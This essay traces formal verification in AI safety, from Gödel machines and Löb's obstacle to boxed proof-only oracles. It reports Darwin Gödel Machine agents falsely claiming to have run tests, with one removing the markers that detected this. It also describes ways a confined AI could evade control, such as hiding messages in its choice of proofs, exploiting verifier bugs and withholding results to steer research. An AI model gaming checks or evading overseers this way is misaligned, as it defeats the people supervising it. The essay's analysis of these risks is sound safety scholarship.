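# From proving the AI's code safe to proving its outputs and environment safe

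## What a formal proof about a machine does and does not say

Formal verification uses mathematics, usually with a computer's help, to prove that a system has a precisely stated property in every case the proof covers. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating systems and processor designs. In the 2000s, some writers on AI risk hoped to prove that a designed agent, and every later version it made of itself, would keep its original goals. But the AI systems that companies went on to build are neural networks trained on data, and they do not contain the kind of code those writers had in mind. Researchers have since turned to proofs about the mathematics and software that AI systems produce, the actions an AI proposes (judged against an explicit mathematical description of its surroundings), and narrow properties of the networks themselves.

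"Proved" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech, and a program of one line is enough to show how.

### A proof about one line of code

Take a program that receives a number x and computes

`y = min(max(x, 0), 10)`

Here max picks the larger of two numbers and min picks the smaller. The program turns any negative x into 0 and anything above 10 into 10. An engineer might put a line like this between a control panel and a pump, so that a typing error can't send the pump a flow setting below 0 or above 10 litres a minute.

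The property to prove is 0 ≤ y ≤ 10. The inner result, m = max(x, 0), is the larger of x and 0, so m ≥ 0. The output y is the smaller of m and 10, so y ≤ 10. Because y equals either m or 10, and both are at least 0, y ≥ 0.

The argument never uses a particular value of x, so it holds for all of them. A test covers only the values someone tries. If x is a 64-bit whole number, it has 2^64 possible values, and a computer trying a billion per second would need more than 580 years to get through them. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, did the same calculation for a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers, and found that trying all 2^54 pairs would have taken over 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish their absence. Very small cases are an exception. An 8-bit x has 256 possible values, so trying all of them amounts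 to a proof.

Anyone who wants to know what a proof is worth needs the answers to four questions. For the pump program they are short.

| Question | Answer for the pump program |
|---|---|
| What object is the proof about? | One line of program text |
| What property does it state? | 0 ≤ y ≤ 10, for every x |
| What does it assume? | x is an ordinary number; min and max behave as in mathematics; the compiler and the chip carry out the line faithfully |
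| What checks it? | A reader following the steps above, or a proof assistant (software in which people write statements and proofs so that a machine can check them) |

### The property and the intention

A specification is the precise statement that a proof has to establish. In formal methods, calling a program "correct" means only that it conforms to its specification. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of a function called inc, whose name suggests that it adds one to a number but whose code subtracts one. The function is provably correct if its specification requires only that its input and output be whole numbers.

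The pump's specification is weak in a similar way. A program that ignores x and always outputs 5 also satisfies 0 ≤ y ≤ 10, so the pump would keep running even if an operator turned the dial to zero. Adding the requirement that y = x whenever x lies between 0 and 10 rules out the constant program, and the original line still passes. But tightening the specification in this way can't settle whether 10 was the right limit. The theorem would remain true even if the hose burst at 8 litres a minute. Somebody chose the number 10, and the evidence for or against that choice has to come from how much flow real hoses can withstand.

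The same gap appears in specifications that people write for fun. The newsletter's author, Hillel Wayne, runs a collection of proved versions of leftpad, a small function that pads a text on the left until it reaches a given length. The blog post *Breaking “provably correct” Leftpad* reports how several of them handled unusual characters. When asked to pad a treble clef sign to length 10, the Java version added eight dashes, while the Haskell and Lean versions added nine. Java counts the clef as two units of text, and the other two languages count it as one. All three versions had been proved correct, but each proof used its own language's definition of "length". A user probably wants text that lines up on the screen, which is much harder to specify. Wayne points out that any such proof would have to incorporate the core Unicode specification, which is 1,243 pages long.

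The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that worked on the early plan to prove an AI safe, conceded in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* that nobody can be fully certain that a formal specification captures everything people care about. MIRI expected specifying "friendliness" in an AI to be much harder than specifying security or safety in ordinary software, because so much of the work is philosophy.

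### Assumptions and the trusted base

Most proofs about programs have the form "if A holds, then P holds", and the A is easy to overlook. The pump proof assumed that x is either below 0 or at least 0. In the floating-point arithmetic that most computers use for fractions, x can also be a special value meaning "not a number", for which neither is true. The proof then needs an extra case, and whether the property still holds depends on how the programming language defines min and max.

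An assumption of this kind went unnoticed in a textbook for two decades. Jon Bentley had proved a binary search program correct and then tested it. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle and discarding half. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) explains that the program found the middle by adding two positions and dividing by two. On a list of about a billion entries, that sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can store and wrap round to a negative number. Bentley had reasoned about mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. His tests missed the fault too, since nobody in the 1980s had lists that long. Computer Things remarks that one could equally well say Bentley proved the wrong property, and the same error can often be classed as either a bad specification or a bad assumption.

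The program also depends on the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, and on the chip that runs them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One compiler, shipped with a popular version of Linux, translated a comparison of two small integers so that 1 came out greater than 255. Since min and max use comparisons, a similar fault could make the pump violate the property proved for its program, even though the proof is correct.

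The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean: the checker, the axioms it starts from, the specification, the hardware and the remaining assumptions. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, have a machine-checked proof for it and give an unusually full account of that proof's trusted base. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code on one family of chips and some 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware works as described and has not been tampered with. On some chips the developers have also verified the compiler's output, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Some assumptions will always remain, because no proof can rule out a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

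A user can also choose to add to the list of what must be trusted. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a few lines that Lean, a widely used proof assistant, accepted as a proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years. The proof used a Lean option that lets the result of running compiled code count as evidence. For one text-handling function, the compiled code disagreed with the logical definition. Given a position far beyond the end of a text, the definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole text. The researchers used this mismatch to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's kernel, the small part that decides whether a proof is accepted, had no flaw. The researchers had added the compiler to the trusted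 base by using the option, and the list of axioms that Lean prints on request for the theorem showed this.

Fairly consistent evidence shows that proofs tend to hold where they apply, and that bugs turn up in these outside parts. Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found errors in its unproved parts, but in six years of processor time they never caught the version then under development generating wrong code, a result no other compiler matched. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described 105 million test runs on a file-compression program with proofs in Lean. The runs exposed one fault in the runtime software that every Lean program depends on, and another in a part of the program for which nobody had written a specification. A project with a proof therefore still needs testing to find faults the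 proof doesn't cover.

### Finding a proof and checking one

In the seventeenth century, Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. In 1903, Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors was hard, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon, without knowing how Cole found them or whether he was honest. The pair of factors is a certificate, meaning hard-to-find but easy-to-check evidence that a property holds.

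A fully written-out proof is also a certificate. Finding one requires searching a vast number of possible steps, while checking one requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, applied this point to processor chips in a 2005 comment that MIRI reprints. He wrote that no known algorithm could find a correctness proof for a chip design unaided within the age of the universe, but that machines can verify the whole proof once people choose the intermediate results. He added that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

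That holds for mechanical checking, but human readers get tired and skip steps. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* cites an estimate by Ralph Boas, who edited the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, that most of the new results in the papers it reviewed were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, so even a checker that rejects everything is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case it is given. A tool can be sound but incomplete. Suppose a tool tracks only the range in which each quantity lies. For the pump program, it computes that max(x, 0) is 0 or more, then that y lies between 0 and 10, which confirms the property for every x. Now suppose the tool is given a second program, z = y − y, and the claim that z is always 0. Because it has recorded only that each y lies between 0 and 10, it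 can establish only that z lies between −10 and 10. That is true but too weak to confirm the claim. The tool's failure to confirm a claim is therefore no evidence that the claim is false. A tool that also recorded that both y's are the same number would succeed here, but it would have to keep track of more information, and the extra work grows steeply in large programs.

Smaragdakis (2016) warns that people who analyse programs by running them often call a tool sound when every bug it reports is real, which is close to the reverse of the usage here. Practical tools also make exceptions to soundness. An article in Communications of the ACM mentions the half-joking term "soundiness", for soundness everywhere except in the language features a tool cannot yet handle.

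Real checkers are themselves software. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) cites an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant now named Rocq. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's authors could have hit such a bug by accident in a way that mattered, and they assume nobody tried to. This reasoning is reasonable for proofs by well-meaning engineers, but much less reassuring when the proof comes from a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept. Trail of Bits' researchers came across the Lean fault while using an AI model to review code.

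### Why general limits do not settle the matter

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine, in finite time, whether each possible program has it.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. We can still prove interesting things about particular programs, as we did for the pump program in one short paragraph. The theorem also allows sound but incomplete tools, because they may return "cannot confirm". And programmers can choose to write only programs whose correctness they know how to show. Dijkstra urged them to do this by building programs from a few kinds of steps, each with a known pattern of reasoning, and to treat a convincing demonstration of correctness as part of their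 job.

Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle with neural networks either, because a single pass through a typical network is a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple steps such as max, so it always finishes. The main obstacle is that the network's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts its numerical weights little by little until its outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. For example, a tiny network that computes a·max(x, 0) − b·max(x − 10, 0) matches the pump program exactly when a and b both equal 1. If training on examples between −20 and 20 stops at a = 1.0001 and b = 1, the error never exceeds 0.002 on that range, and any test there would look excellent. But at x = 1,000,000 the network outputs 110 instead of 10.

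A person can read two weights and spot the problem, but large networks have billions. Nobody chose any of those weights for a purpose or wrote down what each part of the network should do. Much of what people want from the network as a whole has no specification either. Dijkstra held that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible while a mechanism remains a black box, and that the only hope is to use its internal structure. Anyone who has a network's weights can examine that structure, but it is a very large amount of arithmetic that no designer arranged to allow a proof.

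## The original hope of proving an agent's own code safe

The people who first hoped to prove an AI safe were imagining a machine whose designers had written its code and knew what each part was for. Yudkowsky (2006) described this hope in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter published two years later in a book on global catastrophes. His model was the processor chip. A chip could then hold 155 million transistors, and its maker couldn't patch it after selling it, so engineers had good reason to prove the design correct beforehand.

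Such proofs needed people to choose the intermediate results and machines to verify the steps. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might do both, inventing large designs as human mathematicians do and verifying them as reliably as a mechanical checker. Before changing its own code, it would prove that the new version kept the old goals.

Proof is attractive because an AI may rewrite itself many times. If it does so a million times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goals, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If every rewrite instead comes with a machine-checked proof, the main ways to fail are a false axiom, a wrong specification or a bug in the checker. All the rewrites share those weaknesses, so the risk doesn't build up in the same way.

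### A guarantee about goals, not outcomes

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, hoped for a guarantee about what an agent was trying to do, given what it knew. They didn't expect to prove how its dealings with the world would turn out. They gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Inspecting it could not have established that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

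Code runs on a chip, whose behaviour is almost perfectly predictable, while a plan's outcome depends on everything outside the chip. An agent can also recover from a failed plan by correcting its beliefs about the world and trying again. It may never recover from a rewrite that damages its goals, because it would then use those damaged goals to decide what to do next.

Yudkowsky and Salamon's group argued that most agents would want to keep the goals they have. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people killed. But the argument works only if the agent correctly predicts what a change will do to it, and a proof about the new code would let it do that.

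A proof that an AI's goals will stay stable applies to bad goals as well as good ones, so even complete success would have left open which goal to start with and how to write it down. Yudkowsky and colleagues remarked that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They thought an AI might have to learn human values by watching people and asking them questions.

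### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The Singularity Institute's paper pointed to one existing design as a starting point. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how statements of arithmetic can refer to their own provability.

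The machine starts with code that Schmidhuber calls p. One part of p is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world. It can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other part is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to p, including to the searcher itself.

The code also contains axioms, the statements from which every proof must start. They cover four main subjects:

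- **The hardware.** These axioms describe how each step changes the machine's memory. One of them might state that the instruction pointer goes up by one unless the program calls for a jump.
- **The initial software.** The machine can contain a full description of its own code without circularity, since a program can include a routine that prints the program.
- **The environment.** These axioms state whatever the designers know about how the world responds, usually as probabilities.
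- **The utility function.** This is a formula that assigns a number to how well things are going, and the machine's goal is to make that number large.

A typical utility function is the expected total of all future rewards:

`u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]`

Here r(t) is the reward the machine receives at time t, T is the end of its life, and E is the average over the ways the world might respond. Computing time counts against the machine, including the time it spends searching for proofs.

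The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs. They can add lines to a proof only through a fixed set of instructions, such as "add this axiom" or "apply this rule to these two earlier lines". These instructions can't add an invalid line, so the machine doesn't need to check the finished proof. The searcher works in rounds and doubles the time it spends in each one. It gives each candidate program time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance, which is usually higher for shorter programs.

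The searcher is looking for one kind of theorem. For some candidate rewrite and some moment t₁, the theorem must state

`u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)`

If the searcher finds such a proof while there is still time before t₁, the machine flips a reserved bit of memory and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace everything in p, including the searcher and the utility function. But the machine can adopt a new utility function only if doing so is provably better according to the old one.

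Schmidhuber's main theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, switching to a rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for another. The test compares the rewrite only with the present code, but a machine that keeps its present code goes on searching, so the value of not switching already includes every better rewrite it might find later.

The guarantee covers the machine's whole software and states that a change has higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. It assumes that the axioms correctly describe the chip, the code and the world. The rules built into the proof-writing instructions provide the checking. Schmidhuber accepted that physical hardware makes errors, and that a realistic version would have to use statements that are true only with some probability.

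He also acknowledged the machine's limits. It must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, and in some environments it could never prove the value of any improvement. Small rewrites may often be easier to justify than large ones. In his example, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. The robot doesn't need to work out the best route to the supermarket to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home.

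The search could take far too long. Schmidhuber proved that his searcher needs at most a constant multiple of the time taken by the best proof-writing program, but the constant is one divided by that program's probability. If the program has 100 instructions chosen from a set of 50, and all such programs are equally likely, the constant is about 10^170. The machine may later shorten its search, but only after finding a proof that it should.

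The proofs also protect only the formula for u. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A designer may want those bits to signal that a robot has done its job. A rewrite that gets them set some other way would also satisfy the theorem, just as the constant program satisfied the pump's first specification.

### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

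A Gödel machine that improves itself repeatedly must approve successors that will act on proofs nobody has found yet. Schmidhuber held that his design handles this, because a proof that a rewrite is useful already covers its effects on all later rewrites. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent could obtain such a proof. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor of the same kind, which builds another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor.

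The parent is the existing agent, and the child is its successor. The parent reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. Safe(b) means "if the child takes action b, the goal is still met", and □φ means "there is a proof of φ in T". The child has the same safety rule as its parent, so it takes an action b only after proving Safe(b) in T.

By reading the child's code, the parent can establish that for every action b the child takes, □Safe(b) is true. What it needs to know is that Safe(b) is true. To get from one to the other, it needs the step

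`□Safe(b) → Safe(b)`

which means that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. A person who trusts T would grant this at once, but the parent has to derive it inside T.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks the derivation. If T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. The argument uses three facts about provability. If T proves a statement, T can also prove that it does so. T can prove that whatever follows from provable statements by a simple inference is itself provable. And T can prove that □φ implies □□φ. Gödel's technique also supplies, for any φ, a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → φ". The rest takes six steps:

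1. T proves L → (□L → φ), from the way L is built. So T also proves □L → □(□L → φ).
2. It follows that T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 3, this gives □L → φ.
5. But "□L → φ" is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and step 4 then gives φ.

With Safe(b) as φ, if T proved □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b, it would also prove Safe(b) for every b, including actions that would wreck the goal. A theory whose theorems are true can't prove that, so the parent can't prove the step it needs. It can't even approve an exact copy of itself by this route. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

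The parent could avoid the problem by predicting each of the child's actions and proving it safe. But a parent that can do this gains little from a more capable child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that the parent be able to trust the child without predicting its particular actions. They named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The obstacle also seems to affect the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggested that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are real improvements. The machine would have to infer that a rewrite is an improvement from the fact that the searcher will have proved it, and by Löb's theorem, it cannot generally do this.

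### Partial ways round the obstacle

One possible repair is to loosen the parent's standard so that an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Every action then becomes acceptable, even without a proof that it is safe, because the definition lets T prove "if T proves b acceptable, then b is acceptable" for any action b, and by Löb's theorem T then proves b acceptable.

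Another approach gives the parent a stronger theory than the child. The parent reasons in T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, so it can approve a child that reasons in T. Repeating this step ten times allows ten generations of descendants, each with a weaker theory than the last, but the tenth can't approve a child this way. Starting from an infinite tower of theories doesn't help, because every descent from it still ends after finitely many steps. The descendants also become less capable, because weaker theories prove less mathematics.

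Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which trust doesn't diminish like this. One uses an endless series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which may trust the next. Without a further condition, renumbering could turn T₀'s own proofs into proofs in T₁, so T₀ would trust itself and become inconsistent. The construction therefore lets Tₙ trust the next theory only if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. T₀ can prove this for any particular n but not for all n at once, so the renumbering fails.

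As a side effect, the repair lets T₀ prove that T₀ would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which amounts to proving that standard set theory is inconsistent. Mathematicians have no reason to believe this, so it is a poor basis for an agent's reasoning.

The other construction, called parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown whole number k to the theory. As long as k is above zero, the agent may accept a proven statement as true with k lowered by one. If the child proves an action safe for k steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for at least k − 1 steps. An outside observer can interpret k as any whole number, however large, so the guarantee can cover any finite number of steps. The agent never learns what k is, and it's unclear what believing in such a number would mean for a real agent. Both constructions show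 that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out tiling altogether, but neither is a plausible way for a working AI to reason.

### Was proof needed at all?

The proponents never claimed that proof would remove all risk. In MIRI's 2013 post on the limits of mathematical proof, Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, gave examples from cryptography of security proofs that did not guarantee security. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that reading messages sent with his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen text. The proof was correct but did not account for this kind of attack. In another case, researchers presented a digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page security proof, and two years later others broke the scheme and found an error in the proof.

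Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people took it for a promise of complete safety. He wrote that Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in the AI but not prove how it would behave in the physical world. MIRI also did not necessarily expect anyone to verify a whole AI, since only a top layer of control might be simple enough.

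The post also made a much stronger claim, that without a proof an AI "definitely won't work". The cryptographic cases don't support that claim, since they show only that proofs can fail. The argument for it has to rest on the stakes and the number of rewrites. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that he saw no way to aim precisely enough at a friendly AI except through self-modifications that were provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic.

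Critics doubted that limits on provability would matter in practice. They pointed out that engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general method. They thought MIRI should first show why the same tools, or better ones, wouldn't be enough for an AI. This objection has some force, but it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. Engineers usually reason about programs that don't act on proofs, so they rarely need to show that another reasoner as strong as their own theory is correct.

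Another objection was that an agent doesn't need certainty. A poker player bets without seeing the other players' cards, and a delivery company uses a good route without proving that no shorter one exists. An agent with limited time might likewise approve a successor because it is a good bet. The million-rewrite argument is a reply to this objection, since small risks add up over many bets. But it assumes that the errors are independent and that no later version can notice and repair an earlier mistake.

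### From proofs to expected value

Later work on tiling moved towards that second objection. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, without requiring a proof that it meets the goal. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

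Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that looks only at its present situation refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would rewrite itself to pay if it could.

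Demski and his co-authors therefore used updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. This agent pays without rewriting itself. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, and the tiling proof is short. Any plan that includes rewriting has the same outward behaviour as some plan that doesn't, so if results depend only on outward behaviour, rewriting gains nothing. Demski and his co-authors found this proof unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a later decision it can't foresee.

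In a more realistic version, the agent makes each choice when it comes up. Demski and colleagues' main theorem states that, under five assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers an action that rewrites itself. It doesn't need to know which actions it will take later, only that it will pick them by the same rule. One assumption limits each rewrite to a single future response and rules out rewrites that trigger other rewrites. Another requires the agent's estimate of its future choice's value to be at least as high as the value of the best available choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and concede that this assumption almost breaks the Vingean principle.

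They describe the results as mathematical sketches and expect even the improved version they have in mind to be very unrealistic. The follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows some error in the agent's estimate of its future choices. An agent whose estimate is off by a certain amount may then prefer a rewrite by a margin of up to that amount. To rule out this preference, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learned, whichever future response the rewrite would change. After more than a decade, the programme has theorems about idealised agents but no proof about a system that anyone runs.

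### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Other researchers kept the idea of a self-rewriting program but dropped the requirement for a proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, so they tested the changes instead. Their system begins with one coding agent, made up of instructions, tools and routines built around a language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it edit its own code. The system then runs the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent. The archive also keeps weaker agents, because their descendants may be strong.

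After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers left the language model's weights unchanged, so all the gains came from changes to the code around it.

These are large improvements of a kind that no proof-based machine has produced. But the test scores are evidence about the tested tasks and guarantee nothing about other tasks or the agent's goals. A score can also fail to measure what it is meant to. Zhang and Hu's team noticed agents claiming to have run software tests they hadn't run, and asked the system to fix this. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect the false claims.

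The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) identifies the evaluator, which judges whether a change is an improvement, as the recurring bottleneck in self-improving AI. In the survey's initial collection, the number of papers on the subject grew from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The Gödel machine's evaluator was a fixed set of logical rules that could accept only a valid proof. Benchmarks can be used to evaluate far more kinds of change, but a harmful change can also pass them.

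### Why the plan did not carry over to trained networks

Yudkowsky had based his hopes on designs that people understand. He pointed out that civil engineers need only one bridge that they can show will carry 30 tons, and don't have to predict what every possible structure will bear. He drew a comparison between alchemy and the early belief that trained neural networks would be intelligent, and warned that AI might arise from a pile of working algorithms whose makers did not deeply understand the whole.

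Neural networks became far more capable than the comparison with alchemy suggested. The warning that people would understand them poorly was more accurate, and that lack of understanding explains much of why the plan stalled.

A trained network contains no written goal. The Gödel machine's utility function is a formula stored in its code, and every proof refers to it. Engineers do write a formula when they train a network, but it measures errors on the training examples, such as a language model's poor predictions of the next word. An engineer could prove that the training program computes this error correctly and adjusts the weights as intended, but that wouldn't show what the finished model will try to do when a company puts it in charge of its accounts. The tiling theorems don't show this either, because they apply to agents that by definition maximise a stated expected utility, and nobody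 has shown that a trained network is such an agent.

Training also doesn't divide a network into modules with written specifications. A proof about a large program usually checks one part at a time and then combines the results. Deep Blue's programmers had written a search procedure and a rule for scoring positions, so an inspector could check whether each worked correctly. Some researchers try to recover such parts from trained networks and build proofs on them.

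In principle, a Gödel machine could contain a neural network, because the machine's axioms can describe any pattern of bits in memory, including the network's weights. The machine could even prove what the network outputs for one particular input by working through the arithmetic. Proving how the network behaves in every situation it might encounter is difficult, because no designer arranged the weights to make such a proof possible.

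Even if an AI's code were readable, someone would still have to state the desired motive. Researchers at the Singularity Institute thought human values were too complicated to see at a glance, and nobody has since written a formula for "cares about people" that could be used in a proof about a large AI.

A Gödel machine considers one candidate program at a time and tries to prove that switching to it is worthwhile, whereas training changes a network through small adjustments, often many thousands of them. To apply Schmidhuber's test to a single adjustment, someone would have to prove that it increases the network's expected utility, without a written utility function or a usable description of how the network behaves before or after the adjustment.

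## An AI that may only output proofs

People who can't prove anything about an AI's goals can still confine the AI, allow it to output only proofs, and send those proofs to a mechanical checker. The checker needs no information about whoever wrote a proof, so people have to trust the checker and the confinement, but not the AI. An AI used this way is a proof-emitting oracle.

The change gives up a great deal, because the Gödel machine's proofs had to cover how each rewrite would affect everything the machine did afterwards, whereas a proof-emitting oracle proves individual mathematical statements that establish nothing about the oracle itself.

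### From answering questions to proving theorems

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control one. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but found considerable problems even with this narrow role.

An oracle can still be dangerous because people act on its answers. If it writes the code for a powerful new AI and the oracle's owners run that code, it is about as dangerous as the new AI. Also, "do nothing except answer questions" is itself a goal, which the designers would have to specify and somehow instil in the oracle.

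Yudkowsky worked through these worries in an imagined conversation between Alice, who wants to build an oracle, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob replies that it can still manipulate the people who read its messages. She then limits its answer to a few bits and asks which of two policies is better. Bob points out that an AI with bad goals could name whichever policy suits it, so even a one-bit answer can be harmful if the AI is free to choose the bit.

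Alice's last design takes away most of that freedom. Yudkowsky called it the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, after the standard axioms of set theory (ZF for short), from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of their subject. It works as follows:

1. People write a theorem in a formal language before the AI starts work.
2. The confined AI searches for a proof of that theorem from the ZF axioms.
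3. It passes its attempt to a verifier, a simple program inside the same enclosure.
4. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.
5. Everything else is destroyed, including the proof. Alice suggests thermite.

Bob agrees that this might actually be safe. He then complains that it is useless.

### What the single bit guarantees

Suppose people ask about a false statement. If ZF proves only true statements, no valid proof of it exists, so nothing the AI writes can make a sound verifier output 1, regardless of the AI's intelligence or intentions. If the statement does have a proof, the AI can submit one or withhold it.

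The guarantee is therefore one-sided. An output of 1 means the theorem follows from the axioms, but an output of 0 could mean that the theorem is false, that ZF can't settle it, that the AI couldn't find a proof, or that it found one and withheld it. If people also ask for a proof of the negation and get 0 again, they know only that the AI supplied neither proof.

The proof establishes that a mathematical statement follows from ZF. The trusted base includes the axioms, the verifier, the hardware that runs it and the barrier that stops anything other than proofs from getting out. A hostile AI could look for logical flaws in the verifier, or for a programming error that lets a malformed proof take control of the verifier's computer.

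The design also limits how much an AI can communicate. If people fix k theorems in advance, they receive k ones and zeros, so the AI can send at most k bits. The limit is lower if some theorems have no proof, since the AI has no choice about those. Twenty theorems allow at most 2^20 different results, or about a million.

A proof that people read can carry far more information, since a 10-megabyte file contains 80 million bits. A theorem can have an enormous number of valid proofs, which differ in their intermediate results, the order of their steps and the names of their variables. An AI could choose among them to hide a message or influence a reader, and a sound checker would accept any of them because it tests only whether each step follows.

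The timing of an answer can convey information beyond the k bits, so the operators should release every result at a time fixed beforehand. Even a few bits can have large effects if people use each result to choose their next question. For example, an AI might withhold every proof connected with one line of research until its owners gave up and turned to another that suited it better. Committing to the full list of questions in advance prevents this, but it also stops people from using what they learn to choose later questions.

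### The usefulness objection

Bob objects that somebody has to choose the theorem. He says that most of the work at MIRI was thinking up theorems. Its researchers almost never knew exactly which statement they wanted to prove but not whether it was true, and when that did happen, the uncertainty lasted about a week at most. He guesses that if they had always had such an oracle, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would be ahead by a week or a month.

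Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems, for example by outlining a design for a tiling agent. This would make the AI more useful but would also bring back the wide channel. The outline could contain a flaw that its readers don't know how to look for, and the AI could prove a theorem about the design that doesn't address the flaw.

Yudkowsky made a broader version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He was looking for a "pivotal" act, one that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He claimed that no AI output is both powerful enough to do this and simple enough for people to check before using it. A plan's effects depend on a world that its readers can't fully predict, and a more capable AI will consider options they wouldn't think of.

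This is a claim that something does not exist, which is hard to establish, and some readers thought he stated it too confidently. It also doesn't hold for checking in general, since Cole's factors were much harder to find than to check, and the same could be true of a very valuable result. The argument is strongest where nobody can state mathematically what a good answer would be. "This circuit adds any two 64-bit numbers" has a precise meaning, but "this policy makes the world safer" does not, so a checker has nothing to compare the policy with.

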